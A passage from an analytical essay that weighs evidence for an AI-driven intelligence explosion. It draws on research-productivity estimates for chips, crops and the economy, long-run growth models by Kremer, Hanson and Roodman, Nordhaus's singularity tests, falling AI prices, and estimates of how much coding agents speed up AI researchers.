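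Duplicated work does not change r, because r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort, whatever the value of λ. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75 as a check on their results, the annual fall in chip research productivity shrank from 6.8% to 5.1%. That lowers β to about 0.15 and leaves r at about 5. But duplication does slow the loop, because each doubling would take 66% as long as the one before, compared with 57% without duplication.

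### What the chip calculation leaves out

An r of 5 describes how readily research improves chips, but not how much research a chip can do. The loop speeds up only if doubling the transistors raises research output by more than 14%, which may get harder as chips improve. Suppose research behaved like chess and weather prediction in the survey Thorstad cites, so that each doubling of transistors added as much research output as the first chip produced. The first doubling would raise output by 100%, the second by 50% and the third by 33%. By about the seventh, the gain would fall to 14%, and the loop would then slow.

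The effort figures also leave out the cost of building and equipping factories, though they include research by equipment makers. If denser chips required ever more expensive factories, that spending explains part of Moore's law, and somebody would still have to pay for it even if chips could think.

Outside discoveries raise a similar problem because they inflate r. Bloom and colleagues point out that help from another field, such as materials science, would make semiconductor research look more productive, so it can't explain the fall in productivity they found. But if half the growth in transistor counts came from outside the measured research, r would be about 2.6. The estimate of r could also be too low. If Bloom and colleagues missed some of the research done in 1971, effort has grown less than 18-fold and r is higher than 5.

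Transistor counts are also only one measure of a chip. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), a companion to the published study, tests another, the total factor productivity of semiconductor manufacturing. This is the output a factory gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials, so it deals with part of the capital problem. By this measure, β was about 0.3 from 1975 to 2011, which puts r at a little over 3. Counting transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole surface would halve the original estimate of r to about 2.6. All of these estimates of r are above 1.

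The chip record meets one condition for an intelligence explosion by a wide margin, since the difficulty of finding better hardware did not grow fast enough to stop a loop of self-improvement. The record can't show whether the other condition holds, because no chip of that period did research without people.

### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

Other fields look much less promising. The table gives the results from the 2017 version of the study, where r is 1/β. The ranges for crops come from counting research on seeds alone or on seeds and crop protection together.

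| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | fell 12- to 52-fold | 0.1–0.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | fell 6- to 19-fold | 0.2–0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | fell 4- to 12-fold | 0.1–0.3 |
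| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 2- to 11-fold | rose 1.7-fold or fell 4-fold | 0.4 on the narrow count |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 4-fold | fell 9-fold | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 0.3 |

Crop yields grew about 1.5% a year between 1960 and 2015, roughly doubling, while research effort grew several times as fast. Cotton is the one exception in the table. If research on pesticides and herbicides is included, cotton research effort rose by only 70% and became more productive.

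Medicine has no r, because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years, not a steady percentage. Since 1950 the gain in the United States has been about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues instead count the years of life saved per published clinical trial. For cancer, this number rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The productivity of research on new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered somewhat, so that by 2014 the total fall since 1970 was 5-fold. Research in a field can evidently get easier for a decade before it gets harder, so a short record from a young field such as AI could make its future look better than it will be.

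The company figures are the weakest of the set. They use sales as a sign of new ideas, though revenue is a flawed measure of technology. The main sample also leaves out any decade in which a company's sales shrank, on the grounds that innovation can't have caused the fall. Only 469 companies remained for the comparison over three decades. Research productivity fell at most of them but rose at about 12%. When the economists kept shrinking companies in the sample and treated their growth as 1% a year, research productivity still fell 8-fold.

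For the whole economy, progress means growth in total factor productivity, and research effort is calculated from national figures for investment in research, software, books, music and films. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. With either of two other wage adjustments in the online appendix, β falls from 3.4 to about 2.5 and r rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

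Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 14% more research effort than the previous doubling, but doubling the economy's productivity would take about ten times as much effort as the previous doubling, or about six times with the other wage adjustments. If doubling productivity only doubled the research the economy could do, growth would slow.

Part of the gap comes from the difference in units. At 1.5% a year, the economy's productivity takes 46 years to double, while transistor counts doubled every two years. Doubling the transistors on a chip raises a country's output by far less than 100%, because most of the economy consists of other things. Progress in using chips to design better chips could therefore accelerate sharply for some time without raising national productivity much. AI research lies somewhere between these extremes, and neither number is a substitute for measuring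 AI itself.

### Whether ideas or growth became harder to get

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that a gap between research and growth doesn't show that ideas have become scarce. Researchers might be finding as many ideas as ever while regulation, a change in competition or something else stops those ideas from raising output.

To separate the two, they linked Census Bureau records on all private employers in the United States from 1977 to 2021 to patents, which they treat as ideas. The records show the familiar gap, with research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, it got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.7% more by the mid-2010s. Firms whose stock of patents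 grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time. The growth that patents don't explain shrank, especially after 2002.

The choice of firms accounts for some of the disagreement. Among listed companies, which Bloom and colleagues used, patents per dollar fell, but measures that adjust for patent quality rose. Listed companies also produce a shrinking share of American patents, and manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s. Studies of manufacturers and listed companies therefore miss much of the recent work.

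Patents are an imperfect stand-in for ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Unpatented ideas could matter more to growth and be getting scarcer. A more basic problem is that patents per dollar can rise while exponential growth gets more expensive, because a patent doesn't represent a fixed percentage improvement. Suppose a firm's stock of patents grows from 100 to 1,000. To keep the stock growing by 10% a year, the firm needs 10 new patents a year at the start and 100 at the end. If it gets twice as many patents per dollar by then, it still has to spend five times as much.

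The research equation gives the same result. New ideas per researcher rise with the stock of ideas if β is below 1, but a fixed group of researchers can sustain exponential growth only if β is 0. The rise in patents per dollar suggests that β is below 1, much lower than the economy-wide figure of 3.4, but not that it is 0.

This is the best reply available to Bloom and colleagues, who already define an idea in terms of percentage growth. They also mention that established companies might be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. Such research would produce many patents and little growth, but that fits poorly with the finding that a firm's patents are still associated with faster growth in its sales per worker.

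The objection matters most for the economy's low r. If growth had not slowed since the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, because effort rose by that much. For r to be as high as 1, ideas would have had to raise productivity by about 4.3% a year, in line with effort. Actual growth was about 1.5%, so other forces would have had to cancel almost three percentage points of growth every year for decades. Regulation and weaker competition may have slowed growth, but an effect that large seems unlikely. The chip result is less vulnerable to the objection, because Bloom and colleagues measured chips directly rather than inferring progress from sales or national output.

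The two sides also have different implications for AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from Goldschlag's institute, the Economic Innovation Group, says that if ideas are hard to find, AI systems that do the work of a huge number of researchers are exactly what the economy needs. If the trouble comes after the idea, more researchers will help less. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the second possibility as ideas being harder to sell. On that view, AI research could speed up a great deal while most people's incomes rose only slowly. This would be a reason to doubt an economic boom, but not a self-improvement loop confined to AI research, because AI developers use their own ideas and don't have to sell them first.

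### The price of computing

Price records go back much further than records of research effort and are easier to find. Progress accelerated in all six of the long series that Nagy and colleagues studied, but since about 2000 the growth rate of computing per dollar has held steady or fallen a little.

Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, adds that supercomputers were improving more slowly too, in line with the slowdown in Moore's law. He expects physical limits to slow hardware progress further, because many existing technologies are already close to their maximum efficiency. He also argues that the very rapid growth in computing for AI between 2012 and 2018 had not lasted and had become too expensive to sustain.

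Later data count against that last argument. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The expense did not stop the growth, because investors and customers kept paying. Vinding's point about hardware holds up better, since buying more chips raises capacity even if the chips improve slowly.

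Capacity also depends on how the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power. Its index accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. One year of data isn't enough to show whether growth in either measure is speeding up.

### The price of a given level of AI

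AI has become cheaper much faster than computing has. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from the same study. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question, a roughly 725-fold drop in price.

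According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as the price of computing and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973. If the price of chips with the same performance halves about every 20 months, cheaper hardware explains only about a sixth of the fall in AI prices, measured in halvings. Most of the rest must come from better software, smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and price competition between AI companies.

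Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual price falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a second. An average across five tests is more reliable than any one of these estimates, but a different set of tests could easily give a different average.

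The 13-fold rate also varies between levels of ability. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese account of the Epoch AI study, reports that the cost of a score falls fastest when the best models have only just reached it, by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. The decline slows after about two years. For any one level of ability, then, the fall in price resembles the pattern skeptics describe, with rapid early gains followed by smaller ones. The average rate can still hold steady as long as new models keep reaching new levels, because the cost of each new level falls steeply at first.

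Three years is too short to tell whether the average is speeding up, and 爱范儿 reports Epoch AI's warning that some developers may have trained their models to do well on particular tests. The price record also lacks a matching measure of research effort. Over the same three years, AI companies multiplied their spending on computing, by about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Some of the fall in price may therefore come from that extra spending rather than from feedback.

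## Whether the world economy has ever accelerated through feedback

Records of the world economy cover thousands of years, including a huge acceleration and a recent slowdown. If the economy's own feedback caused the acceleration, the skeptics' general rule about self-improving systems fails. The economist Michael Kremer made the best-known argument that feedback caused it.

### More people and more ideas

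Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's claim that technology limits population. When farming improves, the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. The second is that a larger population contains more inventors. Finding an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast.

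Together these make a loop in which better tools feed more people, who invent still better tools. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, which gives

dN/dt = cN²

where N is the population and c is a constant. This is the feedback equation with p at 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

The equation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, but Kremer shows that growth can accelerate even if they do. If land accounts for a third of output, which he considers a generous estimate, doubling the level of technology lets eight times as many people live at the old income. Growth then speeds up as long as each doubling of technology takes less than eight times as much research effort as the one before. Data from Bloom and colleagues imply a figure of roughly six to ten for the modern American economy. An economy of this kind could therefore have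 accelerated, or come close to it, even if ideas had been as hard to find as they are now.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer compared population growth with population size in 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4. The growth rates below follow from his population estimates.

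| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.03% |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

This correlation could also arise if technology sped itself up and population only grew in response. Kremer calculates that the growth rate of technology would then have to rise about eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much. He concludes that larger populations helped speed up technological progress.

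His second test compares regions that had no contact. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If population drives technology, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the Americas. The Old World was the most advanced and had 4.85 people per square kilometre in 1500. The Americas, with cities and elaborate calendars, had 0.36, and mainland Australia had 0.026. Tasmania lacked some mainland tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the technology of all five regions matching their order of size would be 1 in 120.

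The comparison has only five cases, and larger regions may also have had more plants and animals worth domesticating. Kremer's simple model predicts only about a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas. The comparison is good evidence that population helped technology advance, but not that p was 2.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with transitions between them. Hanson fitted this model to estimates of world output since two million BC and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage for comparison.

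| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because Hanson's preferred model treats the industrial revolution as a very gradual transition, still under way when he wrote. Output was doubling about every 15 years at the time, and he expected growth to keep speeding up towards the industrial rate.

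Each human mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it, and output grew a few hundredfold during hunting and again during farming. Hanson calculates that if another transition follows the same pattern, the economy will double about every one to two weeks. The abstract of a newer version of his paper gives the doubling time in days. He suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. In that case, growth can trigger a jump even though p stays at 1 within each mode.

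Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his curve had more adjustable parameters, and three human growth modes are little evidence for predicting a fourth. The forecast for industry has been much too high so far, since a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, more than four times the present rate.

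### Roodman's curve and its date of infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. His series starts at $1.6 billion, the output of 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019. His model includes random shocks, so a plague or a burst of invention in one century affects growth in all later ones.

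Starting from 2019, the model's median year for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse. He doesn't expect output to become infinite. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) updates the model and gives the same median year. Such dates have a poor record. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but population growth began to fall within a decade.

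Roodman also checked how well his model would have predicted each part of history from earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the model's simulated histories. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low at all four data points since 1990. A single smooth curve therefore misses both the surge of the nineteenth century and the steadier growth of recent decades.

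### What the early data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence on premodern growth and questioned whether it had accelerated smoothly. The early figures are too poor to tell whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution. Radiocarbon dates, which offer a more direct view of ancient populations, suggest that farming set off separate accelerations in different regions. If growth did not accelerate smoothly, Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative is that it was irregular within each era, with a rough upper limit on how fast people could grow their economies.

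Kremer's own figures support part of this objection. Between 5000 BC and AD 1500 the population grew 85-fold, but its growth rate rose only about fourfold. Growth was also slower in the first millennium AD than in the thousand years before it. The growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, as p = 2 requires, only from about 1500 to the 1960s.

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. If output increases in proportion to its own level raised to the power p, it reaches infinity in finite time for any p above 1. Roodman estimates p at about 1.55 for world output, which means each doubling takes 68% as long as the last. He accepted that growth may have come in jumps, but pointed out that Hanson's jumps would also lead to extremely fast growth if they continued.

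Garfinkel is right that we can't determine the shape of the curve from the data. The shape matters because a smooth curve would be evidence of feedback working all along, while two or three jumps might each have had their own cause. The size of the acceleration is much less doubtful. Even if the population in 5000 BC was several times larger or smaller than Kremer's figure, growth then was a tiny fraction of its rate in the 1960s.

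### Why richer people broke the loop

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration ended. Population can grow only so fast, because raising children takes time. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise, and above a certain income people choose to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote in 2020.

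After that, extra output no longer turned into extra researchers. In Kremer's loop, doubling technology let the economy support eight times as many people. In a rich economy, doubling productivity roughly doubles researchers' wages too, so the same share of national income pays for no more of them. Technology's long-run growth rate then equals r times the growth rate of the research workforce. With r at 0.3, as in the American economy, a research workforce that grows 1% a year would improve technology by 0.3% a year.

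The United States grew faster than this because it kept moving people and money into research. That can't continue forever, since a country can't employ more than its whole population as researchers.

### Slower growth since the 1960s

Vinding measures the slowdown per doubling of the world economy, which is the right unit for estimating p. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Hyperbolic growth*, he notes that the economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from around 6% to around 3.5% a year. These figures imply a p of about 0.75.

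More recent growth figures are also far below 6%. The World Bank expected 2.7% for 2025 and about the same through 2027, according to NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) gives the same 2.7% for 2014. The World Bank's headline figure gives less weight to fast-growing poorer countries than some other measures do, so it doesn't show that growth has fallen further since Vinding's estimate. The p of 0.75 may be somewhat low because it is measured from a single strong year, 1965, but no reasonable choice of dates since the 1960s gives a p above 1.

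Vinding adds that such a decline over three doublings seems unprecedented, which would suggest that growth has peaked for good. But Kremer's estimates contain a possible precedent. Population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BC, starting from 50 million. Between 1200 and 1500, when there were seven or eight times as many people, it grew by only 0.06% a year, partly because of the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. The fastest growth in history came afterwards. A slowdown that lasts three doublings therefore doesn't rule out another acceleration, although the causes of the medieval slowdown have little in common with falling birth rates.

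### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If AI were starting another acceleration, some effects should appear in economic statistics before growth became extreme. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) worked out what those effects would be and defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year.

His theory depends on how easily computers and other information technology can replace everything else in production. If they replace labour easily, businesses use more and more of the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates. If they don't, even enormous improvements in computing eventually make little difference, because the economy still needs labour and materials. In one simulation with easy replacement and computing that improved 10% a year, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, although labour's share of income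 shrank towards zero.

Nordhaus tested seven predictions on American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates some of these tests every month and adds others. It rates each measure by how unusual its recent values are compared with its behaviour before 2020.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that are quickly getting cheaper | No | Not tracked |
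| Productivity growth rises | No; it averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014 and was no faster after 1990 | Neutral |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes; up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | No; 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Not tracked |
| The stock of capital grows quickly relative to output | No; it fell slightly | Left out, because it could move either way |
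| Information technology and intellectual property make up a growing share of capital | Yes, although the share of computers fell | Strong for software and research, mild for equipment |
| Wages grow faster | No; 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Not tracked |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and found that neither would bring a singularity for about a century. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), the published version, still found that the singularity was not near. But a straight line is an odd way to date an acceleration, since the trends themselves should speed up. The negative results are also weak evidence about the distant future, because growth in his own simulation took decades to become extreme.

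The Stanford lab rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output and productivity growth, which should rise in any economic explosion, are both rated neutral. The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound, because both indicators continue trends that began before the recent advances in AI, and the lab's method deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence. Capital's share of income can also rise because of housing or measurement errors, as Nordhaus warned.

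Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise American productivity. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), infers a large contribution from AI because output in information and communication industries rose in late 2025 while employment there fell. However, The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates that productivity across the whole economy grew about 1.9% in 2025, just under the long-run average of 2%. It also cites economist Jason Furman's calculation that spending on data centres and related capital produced about 90% of American economic growth in the first half of that year, though building data centres raises output whether or not AI makes anyone more productive.

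### Fast machines and slow tasks

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, yet American productivity growth showed no lasting rise. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti explain why in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They attribute much of past growth to automation, which moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But the tasks that people still do are weak links that limit total output.

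Computation is a clear example of this effect. In the nineteenth century, employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add long columns of figures quickly. Machines took over this work, and each calculation has since become trillions of times cheaper. Most of that improvement did little for national output, because there was little left to save once adding figures cost almost nothing.

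Jones and Tonetti's explanation fits the slow growth of recent decades better than the claim that machines stopped improving. It also means that past automation is a poor guide to what would happen if machines could do every task, because no slow human tasks would remain. But until the last few of those tasks are automated, growth could stay near its usual rate even while AI improved very quickly.

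### What each view can take from this

Tyler's claim that an explosion began long ago is right for much of economic history, even under the demanding definition that the percentage growth rate must itself rise. The population growth rate rose several hundredfold between 10,000 BC and the 1960s, and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions suggests that feedback contributed. But this acceleration ended around the 1960s, so it is not evidence that an explosion is happening now.

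Skeptics can't rely on a general rule that self-improving systems don't speed up as they grow, because the same history refutes it. They can still point out that world economic growth has slowed for sixty years, despite far more research and far better computers. But falling birth rates explain a good part of the slowdown, and AI systems don't depend on birth rates.

Yudkowsky blames unchanging human brains for the slow growth of past feedback loops. The population record complicates his argument, because growth accelerated for thousands of years without better brains, as long as the number of people kept rising. AI might therefore restart the old loop by being easy to copy, even if each copy were no better at research than a person. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reaches a similar conclusion from standard economic models, which typically predict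 explosive growth if machines can replace labour very effectively. Higher output would again lead to more researchers, because it would pay for the chips and electricity needed to run more copies of the AI.

The new feedback loop could also run much faster. After 1000 BC, the human population took about 2,500 years to grow eightfold. At the pace Epoch AI estimates for 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grows eightfold in about 16 months. But a copy of an AI system is equivalent to an additional researcher only if it can do a researcher's whole job. If people still have to choose the experiments or check the results, the number of people limits the research, however many copies a company can run.

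## How much more research comes from AI that writes code

AI can't yet do a researcher's whole job, but at some AI companies it already writes most of the code. Code is only one input to research, which is only one input to AI progress, so a very large increase in code may speed up AI progress only modestly.

### Eight times as much code

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report the company published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, meaning the code it accepted into its shared codebase. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the average engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (The report's summary gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output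 per engineer was flat until 2025.)

The 80% share alone doesn't show whether output has grown. If an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week and Claude now writes 800 of those 1,000, the codebase grows no faster, although the engineer has more time for other work. The eightfold rise is more informative, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines regardless of quality.

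Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to those errors for four years, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

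### From code to a researcher's output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked out in July 2026 how much more research eight times the code would yield. He estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises what one researcher gets done. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher worked twice as fast at everything. His simplest model is

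research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps with nothing except coding. Eight times the code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a specific degree. For instance, a researcher may be able to run a quick experiment instead of thinking a question through, but code can't replace a discussion about which questions matter. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation for a range of values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when code replaces other work more easily.

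| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because researchers in the model choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor replacement for other work, they spend less time coding as it gets faster. AI would then have to make coding enormously faster for them to merge eight times as much code, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold rise. The difference in speed-up almost offsets the difference in how well code replaces other work when code output rises about sevenfold or eightfold, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence.

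The result is much more sensitive to β. If coding took 30% of a researcher's time before AI, eight times the code gives an uplift of only 1.87, and if it took 70%, the uplift is 4.29. Philipp Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software, so a β of one half may be too high unless coding includes debugging and testing. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary β.

### How much the extra code is worth

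Kwa gets an uplift of 2.83 by assuming that each new line of code is as valuable as an old one. He considers several reasons why it might not be. One is that AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, and AI made them about 23 times faster at the routine half and 2.8 times faster at the other, the uplift would be 2.49. Other plausible splits give 2.33 to 2.66.

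AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it used to be, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But Kwa doubts that length explains much of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and more than tripled in the next two quarters.

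Researchers may also use AI to write code that does little for their research. For example, Kwa's colleagues have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. People may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun. Considering all this, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

That seems high. Under his simple formula, researchers would need about 6.3 times as much code of the old kind to get an uplift of 2.5, so he is discounting the eightfold rise by only about a fifth. His colleague Nate Rush suggests that if the new code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The same formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April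 2026, with a low-confidence guess of about 1.55.

Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at the rest of their work, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic has some evidence of such help. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

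Anthropic found weaker results for everyday research judgement. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, then asked its models what to do next. An AI judge preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But in a second test, on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

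### From written code to finished software

Studies of other programmers give an idea of how much a large increase in code is worth. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, then compared their output about five to seven months later. The table shows output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI.

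| Output | With agents the developer supervises | With all AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Supervised agents increased the number of lines of code by almost the same factor as at Anthropic, but developers made only about twice as many commits and published 20% more releases. With all AI tools combined, commits rose 180% and releases 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in commits and releases to the human work that each step still requires, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish.

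They also tested whether people simply adopt new tools when about to work harder. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features showed no lasting increase in commits, which makes that explanation unlikely. The release figure may be a little low because it assumes agents working on their own add nothing to releases.

Research code can yield a result as soon as it runs, even if it is never released, so commits and pull requests are probably a better guide to research output than releases. By those measures, eight times as many lines of code seem to amount to about twice as much finished programming work. If programming is half of the job, the uplift would be about 1.4. It could be higher at Anthropic, whose researchers may make better use of AI than the average GitHub user.

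The losses continue after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps didn't rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. This loss matters less for AI research, because an AI company is the main user of its own research code.

### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come just from splitting work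 into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found a 1.46-fold gain. The rest of the growth reached all developers at once and could have come from better AI models or from something else, so the effect of AI is between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers didn't choose at random when to start using AI.

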